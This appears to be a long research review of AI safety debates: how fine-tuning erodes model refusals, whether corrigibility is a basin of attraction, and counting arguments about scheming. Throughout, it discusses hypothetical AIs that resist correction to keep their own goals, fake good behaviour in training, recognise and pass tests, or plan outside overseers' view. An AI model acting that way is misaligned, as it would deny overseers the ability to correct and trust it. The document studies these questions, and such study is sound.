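1. Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of F, and F is large in each of them.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to those directions.
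3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move along the gradient, the gradient itself turns towards the critical directions at some minimum rate γ.

If training follows the gradient continuously for a short time t, the change in the weights is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg,

where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. By the second requirement, the first term contributes almost nothing inside the subspace. By the third, the second term does contribute, and it grows with t². Since the loss of safety depends on the square of the distance moved inside the subspace, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden failure.

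An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose safety depends only on y, with a loss of ½λy², and the fine-tuning loss is −x(1 + cy). At (0, 0), the fine-tuning loss decreases fastest along x, so the first step doesn't affect safety. But once x has increased, fine-tuning also changes y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8.

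This example shows that checking the first update isn't enough, and that a method that blocks movement into the critical directions has to do so throughout training. The example doesn't depend on high dimension.

The third requirement assumes that Hg does not miss the critical subspace. A defender of the reassurance could dispute this, since Hg is just another vector in a space with billions of dimensions and, if it had nothing to do with safety, would miss the subspace as reliably as a random step does. The theorem therefore establishes that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable", as Springer and colleagues put it, only for models and tasks that meet this requirement, and whether real ones do is an empirical question.

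### Assumptions and tests

The theorem also assumes that the original model is exactly optimal for each safety skill, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. Training must follow the gradient smoothly, without the noise of random batches or the per-parameter step sizes of an optimizer like Adam. The result covers only the earliest part of training. If the critical subspace rotates as the weights change, the result also requires the curvature coupling to outweigh that rotation.

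The proof of the fourth-power law also seems to have a gap. The approximation ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and hence to t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could exceed the effect. The law holds in the two-weight example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic. In general, it needs a stronger assumption about the error than the one used in the proof.

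Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two language models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. To check the first requirement, they estimated F for each block of weights from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model, so the steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence than the small number of nonzero ones.

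They also fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated ΔᵀFΔ for the final updates, using compressed versions of Δ and F. When they adjusted all the weights, this overlap score was high for explicitly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice, and low for ordinary tasks. The exception was a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions. Fine-tuning on it raised the harmfulness of the larger model's answers from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but the overlap score was similar to that of an ordinary task.

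The score didn't clearly track harmfulness for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Two LoRA runs on ordinary tasks didn't make the larger model more harmful, contrary to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning did.

These results are good evidence that harmful updates overlap with sensitive directions far more than random steps would. They don't show that curvature caused the overlap, because a gradient that pointed into the subspace from the start would produce the same score. Springer and colleagues also didn't test the fourth-power law or measure the curvature coupling, a measurement they describe as computationally prohibitive. But at least a rough measurement seems feasible. Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction, so one could estimate it by comparing the gradients before and after a very short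 step in that direction, then project the estimate onto the subspace they had already approximated.

### Refusals that fine-tuning overrides

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different mechanism, in which a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal.

In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra safety training complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, it complied with 85.7%. They also used two published methods to select 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but models fine-tuned on these still complied with 53% to 71% of the requests. Avoiding an obvious conflict with safety at the start of fine-tuning therefore isn't enough to preserve it, as Springer and colleagues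 would also predict.

The two accounts disagree about how sharp the safe region is. Springer and colleagues assume that it is sharp in a few directions from the start. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made F about 100 times smaller across most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue of F in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. On this evidence, the region around the safe model starts out fairly flat and gets steeper during fine-tuning, so measurements of the basin made before fine-tuning would soon be out of date.

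When Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the model computes its next word directly from those activations, and copying them would have nearly the same effect wherever the damage was.

The ease of recovery is better evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero. Making the model begin its answer with an apology reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama 3.1, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Such large effects would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

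However, the version whose compliance rose from 0% to 85.7% also did worse on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, with curvature steering the weights towards directions that affect the last layers. Researchers could test this by measuring the curvature coupling in each layer before fine-tuning and checking whether it is largest in the layers where sharpness later rises.

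## The claim that corrigibility is a basin of attraction

Some researchers call corrigibility a basin of attraction because, they argue, an AI that is roughly corrigible will tend to become more so. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it and to help them correct it. The pull these researchers expect has no counterpart in a safety basin, where nothing draws a fine-tuned model back to the middle.

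A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a changing system moves toward the same end state, unlike a loss basin, which is a region where the loss is low. Anyone who claims that a basin of attraction exists therefore has to say what is changing and what drives the change. For corrigibility, the state is what the AI is trying to do, which can change when developers retrain the AI, when the AI learns something new, or when it helps build its successor.

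Suppose that a single number e measures how far an AI is from full corrigibility, and that each version passes on a multiple of its error to the next:

e_new = a · e_old.

If each version of a model multiplies the previous version's error by a, then ten versions reduce the error to 11% of its original size when a = 0.8. The error stays the same size when a = 1 and grows more than sixfold when a = 1.2. To claim that corrigibility is a basin of attraction is to claim that a is below 1 over a wide range of starting errors. We can't learn anything about a by measuring how much noise a model's refusals can withstand.

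### Christiano's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the word broadly. A corrigible AI helps its overseer to find and fix mistakes in it, to stay informed about its behaviour, to keep control of resources, and to make sure that all this remains true. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. The AI acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, as well as it understands them. These include a preference for an AI that the overseer can correct and switch off.
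2. Those particular preferences are easy to predict. Even a crude model of a person is enough to tell that the person would object to being lied to, and more capable AIs should predict this better.
3. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, mistakes included. A corrigible AI would build successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it has misunderstood some of them, it knows that the overseer would want the misunderstandings fixed.
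4. Each version therefore has fewer mistakes than the one before, provided that the first was close enough to start the process.

Christiano thinks AI development could be like walking along the bottom of a ravine. A walker who strays to one side comes back down, and only a jump into a different part of the landscape does lasting harm. He thinks many pessimists instead picture a balance beam, where any misstep ends in a fall.

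His claim doesn't cover an AI that defers to its overseer only because deferring serves long-term values they share. If its values turned out to differ slightly from the overseer's, it would have a reason to stop deferring, and the two would become adversaries.

Christiano also concedes that some small changes to an AI would lead it away from corrigibility. He expects the probable errors to cover only a small part of the space of possible changes, and says the task is to design AIs whose likely successors stay in the region where errors get corrected. He sets aside whether the AI's predictions about its overseer would be accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so step 2 covers only situations like those in training.

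Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will also make it corrigible. Harms would instead make corrigibility the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to keep its principal, the person or group it answers to, able to understand, redirect and stop it. An AI with almost any other goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because a changed AI would no longer pursue it. An AI that aims to empower its principal lacks this reason, and might even look for ways to get better at empowering its principal. Potham and Harms present this as a hypothesis and propose testing whether corrigibility survives as models get larger and receive further training.

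According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially nobody has done that empirical work. A crude test seems possible. Researchers could give a model a known defect, such as a topic on which it resists correction, let it help prepare its successor's training data, and measure whether the defect shrinks. This would estimate *a* for one kind of defect. They would need to repeat the test with many kinds, including some that the model cannot notice.

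### A million ways to drift

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised an objection based on the number of dimensions in a 2020 online post. If a corrigible algorithm has a million parameters, corrigibility is a basin of attraction only if drift along each of the million dimensions leads to a pull back. Each added condition makes the claim less likely.

Byrnes imagined that a shift along one dimension might distort the AI's idea of what it means for people to want something, another its understanding of how people communicate, and a third might damage its ability to monitor itself. It isn't obvious that the AI would recover from all three at once. He acknowledged that this intuitive argument could be misleading.

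The objection has the same form as the coin-flip argument that local minima are rare, and it relies just as heavily on assuming independence. Suppose each of the million pulls back toward corrigibility has a 99.999% chance of existing. The chance that all of them exist is about 1 in 22,000 if they are independent, but still 99.999% if a single cause determines whether they all exist.

Alex Turner replied in the comments that the directions are not independent. By the same reasoning, he pointed out, valleys could not exist in real life. The ground at the lowest point of a valley has to be level to the north, to the north-east, to the north-north-east, and so on without end, yet valleys are common because one geological process shapes the ground in all those directions. (On smooth ground, two of these conditions imply all the others. If the slope is zero to the north and to the east, it is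 zero in every direction.)

Turner also expected the changes an AI actually undergoes to fall within relatively few dimensions. Byrnes wasn't convinced, since every insight an AI might have in its lifetime could change its algorithm in a different way. Turner agreed that this is still a lot of dimensions, but said it is far fewer than if we counted every false idea the AI could have.

Rohin Shah objected that the argument would rule out almost any property of an AI. With "riskiness" in place of "corrigibility", the same reasoning implies that no AI will stay risky, because a million separate drifts would each have to lead back to riskiness. Similarly, 1 + 1 = 2 can be written as an endless list of conditions (the sum isn't 3, isn't 4, and so on), but the length of the list doesn't make it doubtful. Shah granted that more dimensions might make a basin somewhat less plausible, but he denied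 that a large number of dimensions makes it implausible, because one argument may cover all of them.

He added that we can learn nothing from counting dimensions about changes that an intelligent agent chooses. Most ways to handle a drinking glass would break it, but the glasses in people's kitchens are mostly intact.

### Random couplings and a single feedback

A 1972 result by the ecologist Robert May, which nobody in the thread mentioned, helps illustrate this dispute. It concerns systems in which each variable would return to equilibrium if the others were held fixed.

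Such a system can still be unstable, even with only two variables. Suppose that x and y measure two deviations from corrigibility, and that

dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x.

If only x is disturbed, it starts to shrink, and the same is true of y. But their sum satisfies d(x + y)/dt = x + y, so it grows without limit. Checking the million dimensions one at a time would therefore not show that the system is stable, even if every one passed.

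May considered n variables with random couplings:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ.

The term −xᵢ is self-correction of strength 1. The couplings aᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with average zero and typical size s. When n is large, all deviations almost certainly die out if

s√n < 1,

and some almost certainly grow if s√n is greater than 1. With 100 variables, the system tolerates couplings of up to 0.1. With a million, it tolerates only 0.001. At 0.0011, about 1.6% of the system's independent patterns of deviation grow, which is roughly 16,000 patterns.

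This makes Byrnes's worry precise. Many weak side effects can overwhelm self-correction, and the more variables there are, the weaker the side effects must be for the system to stay stable. Turner's reply also becomes precise. If the drift is confined to d dimensions, √d replaces √n, so a system with a million variables that drifts in only 100 dimensions is as easy to stabilise as one with 100 variables.

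Shah's reply in effect drops the assumption that each variable corrects only itself. Suppose one mechanism measures all the variables and uses the values of the couplings to add −Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ to the rate of change of each xᵢ. The couplings then cancel, and every deviation decays at the same rate for any s and any n.

If the mechanism can't observe m of the variables, the couplings from those variables remain, and the condition becomes s√m < 1. With s = 0.01, the mechanism can miss nearly 10,000 variables out of a million before the system becomes unstable. But this assumes the missed variables still correct themselves. If even one of them tends to grow by itself, the system is unstable no matter how well everything else works.

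We can't use any of this to estimate the stability of a real AI, because its parts don't interact at random and May's condition covers only small deviations. But it does show that we can't tell from the number of dimensions whether corrigibility is a basin of attraction unless we also know what produces the correction and what it can detect.

### Where the pull would come from

In his answer to Shah, Byrnes accepted that gradient descent can improve a network along millions of dimensions at once, because a measured loss drives all the changes. If developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and trained the AI on that measure, he would expect the AI to become corrigible and stay so, no matter how many parameters it had.

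But nobody has a way to measure corrigibility directly. A corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons, and an ordinary loss that scores actions would give both the same score. Byrnes therefore thinks the pull toward corrigibility has to come from the AI itself. It would have to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to notice when it was drifting. Changes that make it less corrigible could also damage that understanding, desire, or self-knowledge.

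Byrnes gave the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't let Amazonian frogs go extinct. The exception would almost never matter, so the AI might look more than 99.9% corrigible. Yet it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because it cares about the frogs. He also described how such an exception could arise in an AI that started out corrigible. While studying its supervisor, the AI learns how much she loves a friend, and it gradually comes to care about the friend too. Eventually it decides to obey the supervisor unless she turns against the friend.

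These examples seem stronger than the argument from dimension, because they need only one direction from which the AI doesn't want to return, and they identify a step of Christiano's argument that might fail. Step 3 assumes that an AI with a mistaken idea of its overseer's preferences will see that idea as a mistake. The AI with the frogs is right about what its overseer wants, but it also wants something else.

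Shah replied that any goal can drift in this way, so drift isn't a special reason for pessimism about corrigibility. He thinks AIs that fail to keep a goal stable do so because they lack ability, so such failures should become less common as AIs improve. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but doubted that the improvement would come in time, since an AI might become dangerous before it learned to keep its goals stable.

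Part of the disagreement came from treating two claims as one. A commenter called Vaniver separated them, and both Shah and Byrnes found the distinction helpful. Corrigibility is a stable attractor if an AI that is already corrigible notices and reverses small drifts. It has a broad basin if an AI that is only partly corrigible helps its developers to complete the job. A one-variable system shows the difference:

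dx/dt = −x(1 − x²/r²).

Zero is a stable attractor here for every positive r, but only deviations smaller than r shrink, so the basin is very narrow when r is tiny.

Shah thought Byrnes's objection was about stability, and that counting dimensions is irrelevant to the broad basin, where the AI chooses the changes. Vaniver found the broad basin less plausible than stability, because different gaps in a definition of corrigibility might need different repairs, and some of the resulting AIs might not want any repair. Byrnes doubted even stability, at least until someone works out how to keep an AI's goals fixed while it learns and reflects.

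How much has to stay stable also depends on how corrigibility is defined. *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes that the term mean only not resisting shutdown. It argues that nearly all the other properties usually listed are compatible with an AI's other goals, so an AI that wants roughly what people want might acquire them by default. This definition leaves fewer properties to protect, but the one left is the one that conflicts most directly with having other goals.

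### Faults that testing doesn't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) raises a later objection that doesn't involve dimension. It treats the basin as a description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a fault, understand it and fix it. Corrigibility is supposed to make this process safe for AI by ensuring that the AI doesn't interfere. Gillen expects the process to fix all the visible faults fairly quickly and then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the most important ones.

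He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders can find and fix leaks, drag and poor handling under load. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no number of lake tests will show whether it can, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

For AI, the lake stands for the period when a system has little power, has learned little since training, and hasn't thought much about improving itself. The ocean stands for the period after it has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Gillen lists faults that might appear only then. For example, an AI might behave well by imagining what an overseer would say, but do this only on matters where it thinks the overseer knows more. It would stop once it knew more than the overseer about everything.

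An AI that always defers to its overseer and one that defers only when the overseer knows more will behave identically if the overseer knows more in every test. No amount of testing and fixing will then favour one over the other. The classifiers that relied on shape and on colour had the same problem with only two weights. In a comment, Gillen himself calls this an underspecification argument, meaning that the tests leave more than one possibility open.

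Testing reduces only the part of the error e that someone can observe. The rest passes unchanged from version to version, however corrigible the AI seems, and may suddenly matter when conditions change. Gillen thinks the AI won't be much help, because it too can only speculate about how it would behave in conditions it hasn't met. Training can also make matters worse, because if developers notice bad behaviour and train against it, the behaviour goes away and they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only the evidence.

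Gillen considers two remedies. Developers could introduce the new conditions slowly and keep testing throughout, but by then the AI may be capable enough to recognise a test and pass it. They could also read the reasoning the AI writes down. Gillen objects that an AI can't write down a conflict it hasn't discovered yet, and that current models already do some of their planning without writing it out.

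Gillen concludes that the iterative approach is nearly certain to fail, a much stronger claim than the ship analogy supports. He reached this conclusion by imagining many hidden faults and judging roughly how likely each one is. He acknowledges that this method may overestimate the risk, because it involves setting out to think of faults, or underestimate it if the person using it can't think of the right ones.

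### Responses to Gillen

Seth Herd, who had been fairly optimistic about a corrigibility basin, largely agreed with Gillen in the comments. Herd now thinks that an AI of roughly human ability could help people guess how its successors might go wrong, but that nothing would keep it corrigible once it discovered that its goals differed from people's.

Another commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI is just starting to meet the new conditions and reports each problem as it appears. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes, such as the AI overtaking its overseer's knowledge one subject at a time, but he expects many other changes to be too quick. When an AI examines one of its habits and finds that it doesn't endorse the habit, there may be no period in which it has noticed the problem but still wants to be corrected. The commenter replied that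 people often lose religious faith in stages, with doubts well before the final break, and Gillen called this a decent analogy. How much warning developers would get seems to be an empirical question, and the answer could vary by fault.

Roger Dearnaley disagreed more fundamentally. He argued that any capable AI that is close to aligned will understand that it acts on behalf of people whose interests it doesn't fully know. It will therefore study those interests and correct its own errors, and do more of both as it becomes more capable. On this view, the AI itself keeps the process of correction going.

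Gillen replied that faults of this kind were never the important ones, and that the dangerous faults are those the AI would still endorse after thinking them over, like the exception for the frogs. He also objected that an AI that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Dearnaley accepted this, and is willing to let the AI treat people's instructions as just one more source of evidence if it eventually understands human values better than people can explain them. But then the AI is no longer corrigible in Gillen's sense, and its safety depends on whether it has learned the right values.

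### A basin around human values

The overseer who corrects an AI can also be wrong. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that an AI and its overseer, taken as one system, may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against it, or rush into dangerous new experiences that AI makes possible. A perfectly corrigible AI would help the overseer do any of these things.

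Dai infers that a corrigible AI leads to good outcomes only if there is also a broad basin around human values, so that people who start with distorted values eventually correct them. But such a basin might also correct an AI that tries to learn human values and act on them directly. Corrigibility would then lose much of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

One commenter defended the advantage by arguing that corrigibility mainly guards against locking in mistaken values, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess might make that guess permanent. Dai answered that an overseer who doesn't want to reconsider could also lock in mistaken values. Developers might even notice the mistake more easily in an AI that had learned those values explicitly, because they could inspect them.

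Another commenter guessed that the basin around human values is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, and that people could stay inside it if they were careful enough. Dai doubted they would be, and thought that humanity would then need the basin to happen to be thick along every dimension. That requirement is too strong, because a thin dimension does no harm if nobody makes mistakes along it. But people already make the mistakes on Dai's list, so the basin would have to be thick in at least those directions.

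## Counting arguments about what goals an AI will have

A basin of attraction around good values helps only if training puts an AI inside it. A common drawing makes this look unlikely. A large area represents all the goals an AI could have, a smaller region inside it represents the goals that fit the training data, and a tiny patch of that region represents the goals people would accept. The trained AI is a dot somewhere in the region, and most of the region lies outside the patch.

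### Mind design space

The drawing goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, which warns against generalizing about all possible minds. It argues that a trillion bits can specify 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* pictures all the humans who have ever lived as one tiny dot in this space, and everything outside it as "Artificial Intelligence".

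This argument is a good reply to someone who insists that no AI could want a certain thing. But it doesn't show how likely any goal is, because nobody builds an AI by choosing a trillion bits at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges points out that the minds people might realistically create take up about half of Yudkowsky's diagram, although they are a tiny share of all possible minds. Gyges argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later came to treat the size of the space as evidence about probability. One example is their statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

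### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith set out the most careful version of the argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). It concerns scheming (many researchers call it deceptive alignment), in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power and pursue other goals later.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited stretch of activity that they score as a unit. An AI might score highly because it values collecting those coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific. A schemer, by contrast, could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Whichever it wants, it collects the coins because good behaviour now protects its goal and gives it a chance to act on that goal later. So "more" schemers than non-schemers score highly, and other things equal, we should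 expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it, because it seems to assume that training is equally likely to pick any individual model, when training may favour some kinds over others. Similarly, a city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which says that many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, so without a good reason to think that training avoids schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. He describes this version as "unprincipled and informal", but also says that much of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

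He also shows that a huge ratio needn't be decisive. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 such steps would cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have over a million steps.

However, training can select against schemers only if they differ from honest AIs in some way that affects training. A schemer that behaves perfectly gets the same reward as an honest AI, so a million steps might do nothing to remove it. Carlsmith's main hope here is that scheming takes extra reasoning, which training might select against.

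### Choosing a measure

To say that schemers fill most of a space of goals, we need a measure, a rule that gives every set of goals a size. Nothing about goals determines which measure to use. A drawing of the space hides this problem, because we all agree on how to measure an area of paper. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems to be infinite and needs a measure rather than a count.

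*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line across the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

- 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random,
- 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it,
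- 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

The question has no answer until someone says how to pick the chord.

A very small network has the same problem. Suppose a robot sees a coin and a lamp, each on its left (−1) or its right (+1). It moves right if

w₁·coin + w₂·lamp + b > 0,

and otherwise moves left. Developers want it to go to the coin, but in training the coin and the lamp are always on the same side. Four rules fit the training data: follow the coin, follow the lamp, go right if either object is there, and go right only if both are. The table gives the probability of the intended rule under three measures.

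| Measure | Probability of "follow the coin" |
|---|---|
| Count each rule once | 25% |
| Draw w₁, w₂ and b from the standard bell curve and keep the settings that fit | 36% |
| Favour simplicity by making rules that use both objects ten times less likely | 45% |

The second figure is the share of suitable weight settings for which w₁ − w₂ is greater than the absolute value of b. This share also depends on units. If b is always zero, the share is 50%. If the robot's camera then reports the lamp's position as −3 or +3 instead of −1 or +1, the share falls to 20%, although the robot can still learn the same rules.

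All of these percentages are correct, but they use different measures. To predict the robot's behaviour, we need the measure that matches how likely training is to produce different weights. The experiments on the volume hypothesis showed that gradient descent doesn't always match a random draw of weights that fit the data.

### Why networks generalize at all

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to give the right outputs on new inputs, while one that only memorizes its training data can give any outputs on them. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

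They apply this to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to every training example. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of those functions also gets at least half of the other problems right, yet networks do learn to solve new addition problems.

Belrose and Pope blame the failure of counting arguments on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. They reject the principle in general, and put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

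Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but replied that his own arguments had always been about programs or weight settings. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he called deceptive alignment the default outcome of machine learning. He used Jesus Christ to represent an AI that has the right values built in, Martin Luther with his Bible to represent one that looks up what to value, and Blaise Pascal to represent a deceptive one. He said there is essentially one possible Christ, but several Luthers and a great many Pascals. A critic objected that "only one" makes no sense for weight settings, since infinitely many of them compute the same function. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk.

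Counting programs rather than functions avoids the absurd prediction about addition. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long, and that a program needs 100 bits to add numbers but 600 to store the training examples. The remaining bits can take any values, so 2^900 programs add and only 2^400 memorize. The 2^400 already includes all the different ways those programs answer new problems. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorize by a factor of 2^500, although far more functions memorize than add.

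This way of counting favours simplicity automatically. Steven Byrnes used this fact in his reply to Zack M. Davis, a blogger who thought that a preference for simple goals made counting unnecessary. In Byrnes's example, a program with an acceptable goal has to contain something like "The goal is helpfulness". A schemer's program can stop at "The goal is", and whatever bits come next will serve as its goal. If writing down an acceptable goal takes k bits, schemers have a 2ᵏ-fold advantage in the count.

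Pope had already argued that schemers would also have a disadvantage. A schemer needs circuits to represent its real goal and to work out that doing well in training will serve that goal, and every extra circuit fixes weights that could otherwise take any value. He compared a schemer to an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then deletes it and draws what the user asked for. There are many possible llamas, but far more weight settings draw no llama.

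If the extra circuits cost s bits, the odds in favour of a schemer are roughly

2^(k − s) to 1.

With k = 100 and s = 60, schemers are favoured by about a trillion to one, and swapping the two numbers reverses the odds. Hubinger and Byrnes have reasons to think that s is small. A capable AI needs to plan anyway, and Hubinger argues that a schemer can work out from its own goal how to do well in training, while other AIs may have to store that information separately. But nobody has measured k or s. Hubinger himself says that we don't understand weight space well enough to do the count there, which seems a serious problem for anyone who treats scheming as the default.

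Belrose has said the correct calculation would use the distribution that engineers draw a network's initial weights from, and that such a calculation would no longer be a counting argument. Her later volume estimates with Scherlis use that distribution, but they concern whole trained networks and don't compare schemers with non-schemers.

### What generalization says about schemers

Belrose and Pope's example refutes arguments based on counting functions, but it is much weaker evidence against scheming. Carlsmith replied that a schemer generalizes too, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. It would do as well as an honest AI on ordinary held-out questions, which the memorizing network in their example fails.

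Davis put more weight on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an AI was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data.

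Byrnes doesn't think this carries over, because the game-playing AI was far too simple to scheme. A schemer would go to the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't expose its real goal. More varied data can rule out a mistaken rule that leads to the wrong behaviour on some of the data, but not a goal that leads to the right behaviour on all of it.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a "goal slot" whose contents training could swap while leaving everything else unchanged. They think an AI's goals are a summary of its behaviour, so it makes no sense to count possible goals as if training picked one and the behaviour followed. Carlsmith answered that people have explicit goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. If AIs plan this way, their goals explain their behaviour as well as summarise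 it.

### The two sides now

The best recent argument for concern doesn't rely on a uniform count. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may settle on a simple, dangerous solution even when the data fully specify the behaviour people want. It draws on singular learning theory, which describes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Given n examples, an idealised learner in that theory prefers the region of weight space with the lowest value of

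n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the average loss and λ is the learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose the intended solution has λ = 100, and a shortcut has λ = 50 but an average loss that is higher by 0.001. The learner prefers the shortcut until it has seen about 670,000 examples. Real training isn't this idealised learner, and the paper presents the theory only as a proof of concept. A simple shortcut also needn't be a scheming one.

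Gyges objects that people don't draw minds at random. Developers train AIs on mostly human data, make each system similar to the last, and can study the systems they already have. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause disaster, but denies that the size of mind space makes disaster the expected result. Gyges seems right about the size of the space, but the argument is less reassuring about scheming, because human data contain many examples of job applicants and politicians who misrepresent their motives to get ahead.

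A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* defended the counting argument by saying that friendly goals are a tiny share of the space of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution has no trouble producing legs. Training also puts a lot of specific information into a network, and the dispute is about whether it is the right information. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks a counting argument should get less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AIs.

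*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rates the chance that training will produce undesirable long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's biases and how people use it. This wide range is easier to defend than either an estimate of 0.1% or the claim that models will scheme by default, since both require knowing what training favours.

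### Low-loss paths as a reason for optimism

Davis also used geometry against the counting argument in a 2025 debate about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. In an essay defending similar ideas, Duncan Sabien pictured the training data as a teal shape and the AI as a black one. In his picture, many black shapes would pass the developers' tests, but most wouldn't resemble what the developers had in mind.

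Davis replied that training is more regular than this. He cited Draxler and colleagues' low-loss paths between separately trained networks as evidence that training runs don't end in different basins, where the networks might generalize in wildly different ways. He also cited a 2022 finding by Moschella and colleagues that separately trained models learn such similar internal representations that one model can use another's. Davis thinks it quite probable that everyone will die because of AI, but he considers the counting argument a bad reason to believe it.

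Sabien answered that a bias towards simple functions is real and gives some hope, but isn't strong enough to solve the problem. He added that we should assume nobody knows how to choose the right data. A MIRI employee said the simplest function that fits the data could still look strange to people, and asked why it should be safe. Davis agreed that choosing the data is a serious problem, but said it is separate from the problem of predicting what a network will learn from that data. These answers don't settle whether the paths support Davis's claim that training runs turn out alike.

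They support it only weakly, because a low-loss path constrains what networks do only on the data used to measure the loss. A zero-loss line connected the classifier that relied only on shape to the one that relied only on colour, yet the two disagreed on inputs where shape and colour conflicted. If we add a training example with the right shape but the wrong colour, the line of solutions shrinks to a single point, the network that uses only shape. The solutions are connected in both cases, so we can't tell from connectedness whether the data determine which rule a network will learn.

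Connectedness between solutions may even be a sign that the training data leave much of a network's behavior undetermined. Draxler and colleagues attributed their paths to spare capacity, which also gives a network more ways to fit the same examples. The solutions that Zhang, Kim and colleagues proved to be connected all fit the training data perfectly, but they include any such solutions that do badly on new data.

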